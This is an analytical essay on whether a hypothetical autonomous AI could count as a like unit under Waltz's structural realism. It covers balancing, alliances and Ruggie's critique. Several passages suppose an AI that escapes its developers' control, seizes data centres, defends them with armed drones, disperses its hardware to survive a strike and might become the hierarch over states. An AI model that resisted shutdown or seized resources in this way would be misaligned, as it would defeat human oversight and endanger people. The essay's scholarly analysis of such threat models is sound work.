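# Whether an Autonomous AI Would Be a Like Unit under Structural Realism

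## What structural realism claims and what kind of AI the question supposes

Structural realism, or neorealism, is a theory of international politics that the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz set out in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz points out in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* that tribes, petty principalities, empires, nations and street gangs have all fought wars, and so have states with very different economies, customs and ideologies. Since war recurs among such varied participants, their character cannot be the whole explanation. Waltz explained the rest by the structure of the international system, meaning the way its major independent political actors (its "units") stand in relation to one another.

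For Waltz, those units are states. The question here is what would follow if one of them were an AI that took orders from no government or company and sought power for itself. The AI could be a single system or a group of systems acting as one. Pressure from the other powers might make it arm, form alliances and bargain much as a state does. Or it might be a different kind of actor, whose arrival changed the system itself. No AI held such a position in December 2026, so the question is hypothetical.

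### The three parts of a political structure

Waltz defines a political structure by its ordering principle (whether some units have the right to command others), the functions of its units (the tasks they perform, which may be the same or different), and the distribution of capabilities (how power is spread among the units).

The government of the United States has all three elements of a political structure. Its ordering principle is hierarchy, so generals obey the president and lower courts follow the Supreme Court. Its parts do different jobs, since Congress legislates, the courts judge and the army fights. Capabilities are also spread among the parts in a particular way, as a comparison with Britain shows. A prime minister with a solid majority can usually get a programme through Parliament more easily than a president can get one through Congress.

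In Europe in 1914, nobody had the right to command Germany, Russia or Britain, so the ordering principle was anarchy. Each of them taxed, made laws, ran courts and kept an army, and Serbia did the same on a smaller scale. For Waltz's purposes, these states took on the same tasks and differed in how much each could do.

This is why he drops the second part of the definition when he turns to international politics. Units can divide labour only if they have some assurance that the others will do their share. A court can manage without soldiers because somebody else will enforce its rulings. A state that disbanded its army to concentrate on banking would have no such assurance, so states tend to keep the full set of tasks for themselves, and Waltz calls them "like units". If functions do not vary between units, they cannot explain why one international system differs from another. Of the two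 remaining parts, Waltz sees anarchy as constant in international politics, so his explanations rely mostly on the distribution of capabilities, above all on the number of great powers.

Donnelly (2023), in *The Tripartite Conception of Structure*, observes that scholars of international relations still largely take the three-part definition for granted, though he rejects it as neither accurate nor fruitful. Even if he is right, the definition makes the question about AI more definite, because it separates three places where a new actor could make a difference.

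### Anarchy, self-help and the market

Anarchy in this theory means that states have no authority above them entitled to command, or in Waltz's phrase no "central monopoly of legitimate force". They still trade, sign treaties and keep many of them. But a state that fears a neighbour has no police to call, as a citizen would, so it has to rely on its own arms and whatever allies it can find. Waltz calls this condition self-help.

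Self-help can produce conflict among units that want none. One state may build up its army purely for defence, but its neighbour cannot be sure of that and arms in response. The first state then takes this response as proof that it was right to worry. Realists call this the security dilemma. Waltz uses it to argue that a lust for power is unnecessary to explain competition among states, because a state of war exists whether all states crave power or all seek only safety. An AI could therefore be caught in such a spiral without being malevolent, but it would have to care about its own security, since Waltz assumes that units want at least to survive.

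Waltz modeled his account of how the international system arises on the economic theory of markets. Firms each try to sell their own goods at a profit, and together they unintentionally create a market that none of them can ignore. For example, if wheat is expensive and every farmer plants more, the price falls. No farmer wanted this, and even one who foresaw it could not have prevented it by planting less. In Waltz's account, states likewise create the international system unintentionally, by each looking after itself, and the system then limits what they can do.

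The analogy also shows why the theory leaves out so much about its units. An economist can work out roughly how firms will respond to a price war without studying how each one makes decisions. Waltz likewise proposes to "take firms as firms, and states as states" and to derive expectations from their positions. The theory is tempting for AI because, if position explains most of a unit's behavior, we could say something about a powerful AI's conduct without knowing much about its inner workings, the part people understand least. But the economist must first know that the thing in question is a firm, and we would likewise have to know that the AI is the kind of unit the theory describes.

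Waltz also acknowledged that the comparison between states and firms is loose. Real markets operate inside states, which enforce contracts and forbid firms to use violence against their competitors, but no higher authority protects states from one another.

### What the theory predicts and what it leaves alone

Structural realism's main prediction is that balances of power will keep forming. When one state grows much stronger than the rest, the others build up their own arms (internal balancing) or combine against it (external balancing). Each is trying to avoid domination, and a balance usually results even if none of them intends it. In *Reckless States and Realism* (2009), John Mearsheimer, a realist at the University of Chicago, lists Napoleonic France, Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany as powers that tried to dominate their regions, although by the theory's logic they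 should not have. He adds that Germany and Japan suffered greatly in learning this lesson.

Waltz also expects the number of great powers to affect the mistakes they typically make. Two great powers tend to overreact, since each knows the other is the main danger. When there are several, it is less clear who threatens whom and who should respond, so they tend to miscalculate. Waltz considers miscalculation worse because it is more likely to lead to a war among the great powers.

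The theory does not predict any single state's foreign policy. Waltz illustrates this by comparing 1914 with 1956. In 1914 Germany felt bound to follow Austria-Hungary into war, because the collapse of its main ally would have left it alone in the middle of Europe. In 1956 the United States could disown Britain and France over their attack on Egypt at Suez, because its security hardly depended on them. The distribution of power explains why Germany had so much less freedom to abandon an ally than the United States did, but not why the government in Vienna chose war. Waltz says that question requires a separate theory of foreign policy, just as a theory of markets is not a theory of the individual firm.

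The restriction is a problem for anyone who wants to predict what one particular AI would do. Mearsheimer considers it a problem even for states. Waltz does not assume that states act rationally, and he expects the system to punish the many that act foolishly. Mearsheimer objects that international outcomes depend largely on what the great powers do, so a theory that cannot predict their behaviour is unlikely to predict the outcomes reliably. Waltz can reply that patterns such as balancing recur even as the actors change, but this reply is most convincing when there are many actors and a long run of cases. A single AI among two or three great powers would offer neither, so even if the theory applied in full, it would explain the pressures on the AI better than it would predict the AI's next move.

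Realists also disagree about how much power a state should want. In Waltz's defensive realism, sensible states seek an "appropriate amount" of power and stop there, since seeking more would provoke other states to combine against them. In Mearsheimer's offensive realism, great powers take every good opportunity to gain at their rivals' expense, with dominance as the final goal, because no state can tell how much power will keep it safe in future. In *Mearsheimer's World*, Snyder (2002) traces the disagreement to an unstated premise that Mearsheimer's states value security much more than Waltz's do. Snyder finds it ironic that two structural theorists should disagree over a trait of the units. This matters in practice for an AI, because nobody knows how much security such a system would consider enough, and the structure alone does not settle it.

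### An AI that answers to no one

In this report, an autonomous AI is one that meets three conditions. First, it decides for itself what to do, so no state or company can rewrite its goals or give it an order it must obey. Second, it controls its own computers, electricity and money, and has some way of protecting them. Third, it answers to no one. Others may attack it, as they may attack a state, but no owner can shut it down. An AI agent that works unsupervised for a week on rented servers fails the second condition, and almost certainly the other two.

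The AI must also act as a single unit. Waltz knowingly simplifies by treating each state as a unitary actor, and the same simplification would have to be tolerable for the AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AIs able to copy themselves could become far more numerous than people. A million copies under a single direction could count as one unit, but if they pursued separate ends, they would be closer to a population and might amount to several units or to none.

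Much of the writing on AI and world politics concerns a different case, in which states remain the units and use AI as an instrument. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) begins, as Waltz does, with states that must look after themselves without a central authority, and examines how AI will alter their economic and military power. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) models "agentic AI", meaning AI that can carry out tasks on its own initiative, as an instrument of national power, and predicts that countries with more control over their AI will hold the advantage.

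Waltz's 2000 article *Structural Realism after the Cold War* distinguishes changes *in* the system from changes *of* the system. Waltz thought nuclear weapons were perhaps the greatest change in the means of war in history, but he classed them as a unit-level change because they altered how some states provide for their security while leaving anarchy in place. By the same reasoning, the only direct effect of AI controlled by a state is to add to that state's capabilities. The indirect effects could be very large. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could replace anarchy with hierarchy. But the ruler would still be a state, and structural realism already has a term for a state with too much power.

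The same distinction appears in policy debate. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee by a vice president of the research organisation RAND, treats artificial entities with agency as a problem separate from new weapons and from shifts in national power. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) uses "actor" more loosely. It counts some AI systems as a fourth kind of societal actor, beside people, the state and enterprises, partly because organisations come to depend on them as staff learn to work with them and procedures change to fit their outputs. A hiring algorithm can be an actor in this sense without being independent, since its owner keeps the power to replace it.

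An AI could become independent through deliberate handover or through seizure. In a handover, a government or company gives a system authority and resources, but the system becomes independent only if the giver also surrenders the power to take them back. Rendall and colleagues worry that states might delegate nuclear launch decisions to AI, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating them. But a machine that launches a state's missiles for that state's purposes is still an instrument. In a seizure, an AI escapes its developers' control and acquires resources against the wishes of those who held them. The dependence that *The Digital Gorilla* describes could blur the line between the two routes if people kept the formal right to withdraw a system after losing the practical ability to do so.

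How an AI gained its position would probably affect what happened next. If a government gave it that position, it might start with territory, legal recognition and perhaps a protector, whereas an AI that seized its position would start with enemies who had just seen its capabilities.

Neither has happened. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, treat the loss of control over AI as a future danger that a race between the United States and China could bring about. They also note that a few writers think artificial general intelligence, AI that matches competent humans at most cognitive tasks, has already arrived. Both can be true, because a system may be extremely capable and still run on other people's computers, at their expense and under their orders.

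### Three candidate answers

If an autonomous AI did gain the capabilities of a great power, it might be a like unit, a new great power with an unusual internal makeup. The structure would then change only in the number of great powers. If the United States and China were the two great powers at the time, there would now be three, and Waltz's reasoning about miscalculation would apply. Waltz held that changes in the number of great powers have affected the whole system without transforming it, because each power still has to look after itself.

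Alternatively, the AI could be a different kind of unit, which would affect the parts of the structure that Waltz treated as settled. It might perform tasks that states do not, or leave undone tasks that all states perform. The functions of the units would then vary again, and Waltz's reason for dropping them would fail. Or the AI might come to command the other units, as Rendall and colleagues suggest when they write that a superintelligence beyond human control "might itself become the hierarch". That would end anarchy and the kind of politics that the theory sets out to explain. The two changes are separate, since an AI could be unlike any state without ruling anyone.

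The remaining possibility is that an autonomous AI would not be a unit at all, however much influence it had. Waltz reached this conclusion about several things that other scholars treated as independent actors. When some argued that power was passing from states to markets, Waltz replied that stronger states step in when the loss becomes serious. NATO, the Western military alliance, outlived the Soviet threat that had brought it into being, and some scholars took this as a sign that institutions become independent of the states that create them. Waltz answered that a bureaucracy can help to sustain an organisation, as NATO's 2,640 headquarters officials in 1993 presumably did, since most would have wanted to keep their jobs, but that states decide its fate. An AI that seemed to run its own affairs, but that a government could shut down by cutting off its electricity, would be in much the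 same position as NATO.

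## Whether an AI meets Waltz's definition of a like unit

In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz explains the term "like units" in two ways. He says that each state is an autonomous political unit, which decides for itself how to deal with its problems. He also says that states do much the same work, since each makes laws, raises revenue, defends itself and supplies most of what its citizens consume.

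These explanations give two tests. A unit passes the autonomy test if it decides for itself, and the task test if it also performs the tasks that states perform. Nearly all of Waltz's examples of states, from Costa Rica to the Soviet Union, passed both, so he had little reason to say which mattered more, but an AI could pass only one.

### Sovereignty as deciding for oneself

Waltz treats autonomy and sovereignty as the same thing. A state can be poor, dependent on others and short of good options and still be sovereign, as long as it chooses among the options it has, including whether to ask for help and accept conditions in return. Finland, for example, stayed out of NATO during the Cold War largely because it had a long border with the Soviet Union and did not want to provoke it. Finland was still sovereign by Waltz's definition because its own government made the decision, despite heavy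 pressure. Texas has a much larger economy than Finland, but it is not sovereign because it cannot sign an alliance or stay out of an American war.

Suppose an AI controls a group of data centres on a stretch of coast, along with a power station, several billion dollars and a fleet of armed drones that guards the site. It has no citizens and takes orders from no one.

This AI passes the autonomy test. It decides how to divide its electricity, whether to pay a neighbouring government for the use of a cable, and what to do if that government threatens to cut the cable. It has to buy chips from abroad, perhaps at a high price, but so do most states. A supplier who charges too much has bargaining power over the AI but no authority over it. An engineer who could log in and change the AI's goals would have authority over it, because the AI would decide for itself only as long as the engineer allowed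 it.

By Waltz's standard, an AI is autonomous if nobody can give it orders now, even if its goals came from the company that trained it. Waltz takes states with whatever traditions, objectives and desires they have, without asking where these came from. One might object that a trained AI's decisions are never really its own, but no state chose its own history either.

### The tasks one by one

The coastal AI most resembles a state in defence. The drones protect the site as an army protects a country, and the AI decides when to use them.

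The AI's income would be only an analogue of state revenue, because states mostly compel people to pay taxes and the AI has nobody to tax. It would have to earn its money, perhaps by selling software or trading in financial markets. Some states also live largely by selling things, as Kuwait does with oil, but Kuwait could tax its residents if the oil money ran short. The AI would have only customers, and it could not compel them to keep paying.

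The analogue for law is weaker. Waltz lists making, executing and interpreting laws among the things every state does. The AI could write rules for its copies, check that they followed them, and settle disagreements between copies about what a rule means. However, laws are normally meant for people who might break them. If the copies always comply, the AI's rules are more like one person's habits than a legal code. If the copies sometimes rebel, the AI has something like subjects but is harder to treat as a single actor.

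Waltz notes that each state supplies, mostly from its own resources, the food, clothing, housing and transport that its citizens use, and that nearly all states have taken on more work in education and health. The AI has no comparable task because it has no one to feed, teach or heal. It needs power, cooling and spare parts, but supplying these is closer to a government heating its own offices than to a country feeding its population.

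A unit can lack a few of the tasks states perform and still qualify, since Waltz claims only that most tasks are common to all states. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, and he still counts it as a like unit. The coastal AI fails the task test because it does not govern anyone, and most of what states do is part of governing people.

The AI fails the task test because it has no subjects to govern, not because it is a machine. If the same AI ran a port city of 200,000 people, with taxes, courts and hospitals, it would pass both tests. A band of human mercenaries with a fortress but no subjects would fail the task test too. An AI that received an inhabited territory from a government would therefore be much closer to a state than one that had seized some data centres.

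### Evidence for the autonomy test

Waltz comes closest to defining "like units" when he writes that calling states like units means that each is "an autonomous political unit". He discusses states' tasks afterwards, when he explains how such different states can belong in one category. This order somewhat supports the autonomy test.

Waltz also says that the main political units of an era define its structure, whether they are "city states, empires, or nations". Venice, the Ottoman Empire and modern France would all qualify, but all three ruled people. The passage is therefore good evidence that he did not care about a unit's form of government, but weaker evidence that he would have accepted a unit with nobody to govern.

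Waltz's comparison of states to firms has a similar limit. He wants to count states the way an economist counts firms, which are like units in a market whatever their form. A family bakery and a multinational are two firms that differ in size. But the bakery is a firm because it sells something, so the definition of a firm already includes a task.

Waltz's account of balancing is better evidence. According to him, balance-of-power politics prevails wherever the order is anarchic and its units wish to survive. Neither condition involves taxes, courts or citizens. If the coastal AI doubled its drone fleet, two neighbouring states could arm or form an alliance against it, and it could look for an ally of its own. This could happen whether or not the AI ran any schools, but it would depend on the AI wishing to survive, which one cannot take for granted.

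Mearsheimer states more explicitly than Waltz that realism requires only anarchy and that the kind of political unit in the system does not matter. He gives part of his reasoning in a textbook chapter that Ndzendze and Marwala (2023) quote at length in *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories*. There he treats states as black boxes, "assumed to be alike" except that some have more power than others. But in that passage he is setting aside the difference between democracies and autocracies, which is a smaller step than setting aside the difference between a country and an AI.

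In the same chapter, Mearsheimer derives competition for power from five assumptions. He assumes that powerful states are the main actors in an anarchic system, that they can harm one another, that they cannot be certain of one another's intentions, that they want to survive, and that they act rationally. Most of these assumptions would still make sense if an autonomous AI replaced one of the states. The survival assumption fits least well, because Mearsheimer takes survival to include keeping one's territory. An AI that could move its copies to another continent might give up a site that a state would fight for.

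A formal version of realism goes further in leaving the state out. Poulshock (2019), in *The Foundations of Political Realism*, defines an agent as an individual, or a collection of individuals acting in concert, and power as the ability to affect the power of other agents. Agents can spend power to strengthen others or to weaken them, and their own power runs down if they do not renew it. They want to be strong and want everyone else to be weak. Poulshock expresses these two wishes in a utility function:

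$$u_i = \frac{s_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j^2}, \qquad \alpha > 2$$

$s_i$ is the agent's own power, and the sum in the denominator covers every agent, including itself. A higher $\alpha$ means the agent gives more weight to its own growth and less to its rivals' weakness.

Suppose an AI and two states have one unit of power each. The AI's utility is 1/(1 + 1 + 1), or one third. If the two states fight until each has half a unit left, the AI's utility rises to 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds, although it has gained no power. The formula also makes agents prefer divided rivals. An AI with one unit of power scores 1/6 against five rivals with one unit each, but 1/26 against a single rival with five.

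Poulshock found preferences like these when he ranked the possible relationships among three equally strong agents. One of the best situations for an agent was to stand aside while the other two attacked each other, which some realists call bloodletting. One of the worst was to be attacked by the other two in an alliance.

So a theory can be recognisably realist without mentioning any task of government. But Poulshock assumes that agents want power, and he picked his parameter values because they seemed to produce the behaviour he was looking for. The model is therefore evidence about what realism needs to work, but it provides little evidence about what an actual AI would want.

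### Evidence for the task test

Waltz's argument depends on the passages about tasks, so they can't be treated as loose wording. He can leave functions out of international structure only because like units spend their time "duplicating one another's activities".

If "like" meant only "autonomous", Waltz's conclusion would not follow. Autonomous units can do different things, and it may matter which of them does what. Ten independent craftsmen in a village are all autonomous, but one bakes and another mends roofs, and the village would change if the baker left. In *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity* (1983), John Ruggie read Waltz's theory as resting on self-help by political units. He objected that Waltz had dropped functions too quickly. The chartered companies that once both traded and governed are also awkward cases for Waltz.

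Waltz could reply that the craftsmen can specialise because they live under a shared law, which states lack. On this view, anarchy pushes autonomous units towards the same tasks, and a new unit need not perform them all from the start.

This reply is mostly right, but it assumes that the units have the same needs. Every state has people to feed and protect. The coastal AI needs no food, so growing none does not make it dependent on others. It would be specialising in the sense that concerns Waltz if it left its defence to the United States and ran American laboratories in return.

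Waltz states the conditions for balancing without mentioning tasks, so the autonomy test is better for judging whether balancing would extend to an AI. To judge whether he could still leave functions out of his theory once an AI had joined the system, the task test is more useful. The coastal AI might arm and seek allies much as a state does and still be a problem for Waltz's claim that all units perform the same tasks.

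### How powerful the AI would have to be

A unit can pass both tests without affecting the structure, because Waltz defines structure by the major actors only. If Costa Rica disappeared, the number of great powers would stay the same. Economists similarly call a market an oligopoly when a few firms dominate it, even if it also has many small firms.

Waltz used this point against scholars who argued in the 1960s and 1970s that multinational corporations had made state-centred theory obsolete. He agreed that corporations mattered, but wrote that a theory without states at its centre would be needed only if non-state actors came to rival or surpass the great powers, "not just a few of the minor ones". He saw no sign of that. As with markets, he expected states to step in when enough was at stake. He also noted that firms die much more often than states. He would bet on states such as Thailand,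 and "perhaps even on Uganda", over firms such as Ford and IBM to still exist in a hundred years.

To be a great power, an AI would have to be as powerful as the United States or China. Being richer or better armed than a small country would not be enough. Waltz ranks states by population and territory, resources, economic capability, military strength, and political stability and competence. He insists on taking all of these together, so great strength in one does not make a great power.

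The coastal AI has a population of zero, but population counts because people work, fight and pay taxes, and copies of an AI could do some of this. Mearsheimer uses "latent power" to mean the wealth and population that a state can turn into military strength. Ndzendze and Marwala take up this idea and, for the age of AI, suggest looking at a country's AI developers and engineers relative to its population, instead of at all its people. For an AI with no country, the natural equivalent would be the number of copies it could keep running, which depends on chips and electricity. Losing its supply of chips would then hurt it much as losing workers and soldiers hurts a state.

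Its defences would also have to be much better. Armed drones might hold off the police or a small army, but a great power could destroy the data centres with missiles from a thousand kilometres away. To be safe from that, the AI would need hardware in enough places to survive an attack, and probably the ability to retaliate afterwards, which nuclear strategists call a second-strike capability.

Money would help an AI less than one might expect, because governments can freeze money held in their banks. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, but Russia kept going because it had its own oil, farms, factories and taxpayers. An AI with most of its wealth in foreign banks and no economy of its own might not keep going after a similar freeze.

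As a rough test, an AI counts as a great power if another great power that seriously tried to shut it down would probably fail, or would suffer losses as heavy as those of a great-power war. If the attempt would probably succeed with bearable losses, the AI is at most a minor unit, even if its neighbours have good reason to fear it.

Waltz points out that when there are more than two great powers, they seek security through alliances as well as their own efforts. If an autonomous AI joined the United States and China as a third great power, each country would have a reason to seek an alliance with it, or at least to keep it from siding with the other.

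### The question in writing on AI and international relations

When Mearsheimer (2026) looks fifty years ahead in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, he asks only which countries are likely to be great powers.

Ndzendze and Marwala consider what AI changes in each of the main theories of international relations. In their chapter on realism, they propose a measure of the "AI balance of power". It adds a country's innovation score, its AI patents and technology's share of its exports, then subtracts the rival's total. Because the measure compares countries, it would not count an AI that belonged to no country.

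Ndzendze and Marwala think that AI causes trouble for realism because of the role companies play in it. A US government commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, concluded that the government could not compete in AI without industry and universities. Ndzendze and Marwala call this an affront to structural realism, and they consider the theory's difficulty with a world in which corporations produce much of the AI to be a major drawback. Waltz's answer to the multinationals would apply here too. A company that makes powerful AI is still subject to a state that can regulate it or take it over, unless the company grows strong enough to resist.

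In an earlier chapter, Ndzendze and Marwala briefly consider whether AI itself might be an actor. They ask whether it has become a "unit of analysis" in international relations, and answer that it has not, "at least yet", because it depends on human control. This is not quite the question of whether an AI could be a like unit, since a unit of analysis is something scholars choose to study, while a unit in Waltz's sense is one of the parts that make up the system. Still, their reason is in effect the autonomy test. They do not object that AI lacks citizens or collects no taxes, so their objection would not apply to an AI free of human control.

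Arsenault's *Review* (2023) of the book criticises the realism chapter for not considering whether non-human agency could eventually challenge the assumption that states are the primary actors. Arsenault cites Ryan Kiggins, who argues that weapons and other systems now make so many decisions on their own that the field must reconsider what counts as an international actor. The criticism of the chapter is fair, but it does not account for the short passage in which Ndzendze and Marwala raise the possibility and leave it open.

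Arsenault also grants that AI could not act beyond its programmed instructions, and so did not have agency. That does not describe the AI agents of 2026, which choose their own steps through long tasks. But this kind of agency is not enough to pass the autonomy test. A drone that selects its own targets, for example, is still a state's instrument as long as a government can ground it.

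## How the arrival of a different kind of unit could change the system's structure

An autonomous AI strong enough to count as a great power would at least change the distribution of capabilities. It might also change the way units are separated from one another, which Waltz left out of his theory, or it might end anarchy. Structural realism covers the first of these changes most fully.

### A third great power

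Suppose the United States has 10 points of power and China has 8. With only two great powers, neither can find an ally strong enough to matter much, so each relies mainly on its own arms and economy. An independent AI with 6 points then becomes a third great power. Any two of the three are now stronger together than the third, since even the two weakest, China and the AI, have 14 points against America's 10. Each power has to worry that the other two will ally against it, and each has something to offer as an ally.

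The AI could have this effect while being much weaker than either country. With 3 units of power it would still lift China's side from 8 to 11, though with only 1 it could not tip the balance and would matter about as much as a small state. In practice, allies' power does not add up so neatly, because they quarrel, hold back and wait for each other to fight. But the example shows why a third power can matter more than its size suggests.

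Waltz expects states, when they are free to choose, to join the weaker side, because the stronger side threatens them. Here, China and the AI would tend to combine against the United States. If the AI grew to 12 units, it would be the strongest of the three, and the United States and China would have reason to combine against it. Whether states balanced with the AI or against it would depend on its rank, not on whether it was human. States have overlooked large differences before. Churchill had opposed Soviet communism for two decades, but Britain signed an agreement with the Soviet Union within three weeks after Germany invaded it in 1941.

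Ruggie points out in *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity* that Waltz's theory predicts that units will try to balance, but not which alliances will form. Alliances also depend on information, on how hard it is to reach a deal and on the traits of the units. An AI might be a difficult ally in all these respects. China could inspect another country's troops, but it would struggle to find out whether another copy of the AI was also negotiating with Washington.

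Waltz also thought that three was an especially unstable number of great powers, since two of them can attack the third, divide its resources and return the system to two powers. An AI might be a tempting target because its conqueror would gain chips and power stations that any owner could use, whereas a conqueror of China would have to rule 1.4 billion unwilling people. The AI could reduce the temptation by preparing to destroy its own hardware if it lost, much as retreating armies burn crops.

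Nuclear weapons would limit what any of the three could gain by force. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that a state with artificial general intelligence (AGI) would still be vulnerable to another state's nuclear weapons. A strike that destroyed all of an enemy's weapons at once would be extremely complex, and nobody could test it realistically. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its bombs. Fearon is writing about states that have AI, but an AI acting for itself would face the same obstacles. The United States could therefore remain secure against invasion even if the AI's economy became larger than the American economy. But this protection would work only if the AI had something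 to lose and cared about losing it.

Karl Mueller, in the same collection, adds that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's technology. A government that fears a disarming strike may attack first, even if such a strike is technically impossible. An independent AI would probably be most at risk of this kind of attack while it was still becoming a power. It could use the methods Mueller considers for states: hardening and hiding its facilities, threatening retaliation, or offering other powers enough to make peace attractive. Threats of retaliation would be less useful against sabotage and cyberattacks, because the AI might not know whom to punish.

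Sarah Kreps is more hopeful about AGI itself. She thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty about what rivals can do, and that AGI could eventually help governments predict events and understand one another. This might offset the miscalculation that Waltz expects among three or more great powers. But if the AGI that forecasts best is also one of three rivals, the other two have good reason to distrust its forecasts.

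### Whether states would unite against an AI

Governments have said more about preventing an independent AI than about dealing with one. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his proposal for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will seek during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The compact would require that people be able to tell when an AI is going wrong and step in. Developers would report risks and incidents, and independent experts would check how the developers managed them. Burnham is especially worried about AI that improves itself without human direction.

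If the compact worked, no AI would become a unit. Burnham's call is also weak evidence about how states would regard an AI that became one. Stephen Walt, a realist who revised Waltz's account of balancing in the 1980s, argued that states balance against the power that threatens them most, even if it is not the strongest. If governments saw any AI outside human control as a threat, the United States and China might combine against an AI with only 6 units, or even 3. The kind of unit would then affect who balanced against whom, which Waltz's version of the theory does not allow.

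Waltz would doubt that shared fear was enough to hold states to an agreement to shun the AI. He thought states often agree about what the world needs but fail to provide it, because each looks first at what it would have to give up and who else would gain. "Necessities do not create possibilities," he wrote. A state close to defeat could gain a great deal by breaking such an agreement. If the United States were about to defeat China, for example, an alliance with the AI might be China's best hope. But Waltz also thought that great powers are more likely to act for the sake of the whole system when there are few of them. By that reasoning, an agreement between Washington and Beijing alone would be easier to reach than one among five great powers.

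The American government receives advice both to cooperate with China on AI and to compete with it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends talks with China about AI. The two countries' leaders had discussed AI in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. But CNAS also recommends that the United States prepare to steal AGI technology if China develops it first.

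CNAS lists a large-scale loss of control among five ways AGI could affect the balance between the United States and China. It treats an escaped AI as an event that weakens one of them. By Waltz's reasoning, the weakened country or its rival might then seek the AI's help.

### Ruggie's argument from medieval Europe

Powers can be counted only if it is clear where one ends and another begins. Ruggie argues against Waltz that these boundaries were not clear in medieval Europe.

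Waltz held that an international structure changes only when anarchy gives way to hierarchy or the distribution of capabilities changes. Ruggie tested this claim against the shift from medieval to modern Europe, which he considered the most important change in international politics in a thousand years. Medieval Europe was an anarchy by Waltz's own account, and historians agree that neither the pope nor the emperor had central authority over everyone else. Modern Europe was also an anarchy, so the ordering principle had not changed.

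Ruggie argues that capabilities cannot explain the difference either. Many of the most important medieval units were early versions of the major nation states. Ranking all the medieval actors on one scale of power also makes little sense, because people at the time did not agree on what counted as a member of the system. Kings, cities, merchant leagues and even universities were legitimate political actors for some purposes. Any of them might have the right to send an ambassador, depending on its status and the business at hand.

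According to Ruggie, the change was in the principle of separation, the basis on which units are marked off from one another. In medieval Europe, several people commonly held titles to the same property, and a lord held his land on condition that he met obligations to someone else. Ruggie borrows an example from the historian Joseph Strayer, in which a king of France sends three letters on the same day. One goes to the count of Flanders, a very independent vassal of the king. Another goes to the count of Luxembourg, a prince of the Holy Roman Empire who also receives a yearly pension from the French king as a kind of fief. The last goes to the king of Sicily, who rules a sovereign state but is also a prince of the French royal house. It is hard to say which of these letters belong to foreign policy. As late as 1547, France had four secretaries of state, each responsible for a quarter of the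 country and the foreign lands next to it.

Modern states claim exclusive territory instead. Ruggie compares this with private property, whose main feature is the owner's right to keep others out. Once states excluded one another so thoroughly, they had to make exceptions for embassies in order to communicate. Ruggie, quoting the historian Garrett Mattingly, calls these embassies "little islands of alien sovereignty".

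Ruggie thought Waltz had overlooked this change because Waltz took "differentiation" to mean that units differ, whereas Ruggie took it to mean that they are separate. Two identical fields can have a fence between them, and two owners can share the rights to one field. On Ruggie's reading, the second part of Waltz's definition of structure still matters even if every unit performs the same tasks.

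The change also affected how units dealt with one another. When modern states bargain, each expects to receive roughly as much as it gives. Medieval parties also considered each other's rank and dignity, so a fair exchange between a king and a town did not have to be equal. Medieval Europe was anarchic too, so anarchy alone does not explain the modern kind of bargaining, which Waltz had derived from it.

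Ruggie also disagreed with Waltz's definition of sovereignty as deciding for oneself. He thought sovereignty was more like ownership, which depends on others accepting it. An AI that guarded its data centres with drones could be autonomous, but it would be sovereign in this sense only if governments accepted that the sites were its own.

### Waltz's reply and later theories

Waltz (1986), in *Reflections on Theory of International Politics*, answered Ruggie and other critics without changing his definition of structure. According to Buzan and Albert (2010), in *Differentiation*, he still reserved functional differentiation for hierarchies and excluded it from anarchic systems. Waltz agreed that changes of system start within the units, but he thought a theory of structure could leave other theories to explain those changes, as an economist can explain the price of cars without explaining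 who invented them.

This reply is not enough, because exclusive territory is a relation between units, whereas a form of government is a trait of a single unit. France cannot have an exclusive border with Spain unless Spain treats it as one. Since Waltz defines structure by how units stand in relation to one another, it is hard to see why he should leave this relation out. He has a better defence if medieval rulers armed, allied and fought much as later states did, because leaving out the principle of separation would then have done the theory little harm.

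Barry Buzan, Charles Jones and Richard Little largely sided with Ruggie in *The Logic of Anarchy* (1993). They argued that units in an anarchic system can perform different functions, so the absence of a ruler does not guarantee like units. An independent AI among states would be an example of a functionally different unit under anarchy.

Buzan and Albert think this debate defined functions too narrowly, as functions of government. They take a broader scheme from sociology. In a *segmentary* system, the parts are equal and alike, as clans and Waltz's states are. In a *stratified* system, some parts rank above others, as in an empire. In a *functionally differentiated* system, the parts specialise, for example in law, trade, religion or science. Real systems usually contain all three forms, so one has to ask which is dominant. Medieval Europe was stratified, with popes, emperors and nobles,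 but it also had specialised bodies such as churches and guilds.

On this view, an AI could be a new kind of unit without changing the system much. Suppose an AI handled international payments for half the world's banks and governed nobody. It would be a specialist in finance, as some existing actors already are. States would remain dominant as long as they made the rules for payments and could enforce them. Buzan and Albert add that serious functional differentiation at the international level would almost certainly mean counting firms, associations and perhaps even individuals as units. A theory that counted the AI as a unit on these grounds would therefore have to count many other actors too.

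Specialisation within countries does not always spread to the international system. After the Middle Ages, the leading European countries developed increasingly separate economic, legal and scientific institutions. Over the same period, the European system became more uniform, as sovereign states came to treat one another as formal equals. AI could similarly transform every national economy while states continued to deal with one another much as before.

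Buzan and Albert also object that Waltz took the idea of similar parts from the sociologist Émile Durkheim but left out the society they belong to, which Durkheim believed was held together by shared beliefs. Among states, the shared belief is roughly that each is sovereign and formally equal to the others. States might refuse to recognize an AI in this way. For Waltz, that would matter little if the AI was powerful enough. If Buzan and Albert are right, the AI could be a major power without being covered by the normal rules about treaties and ambassadors.

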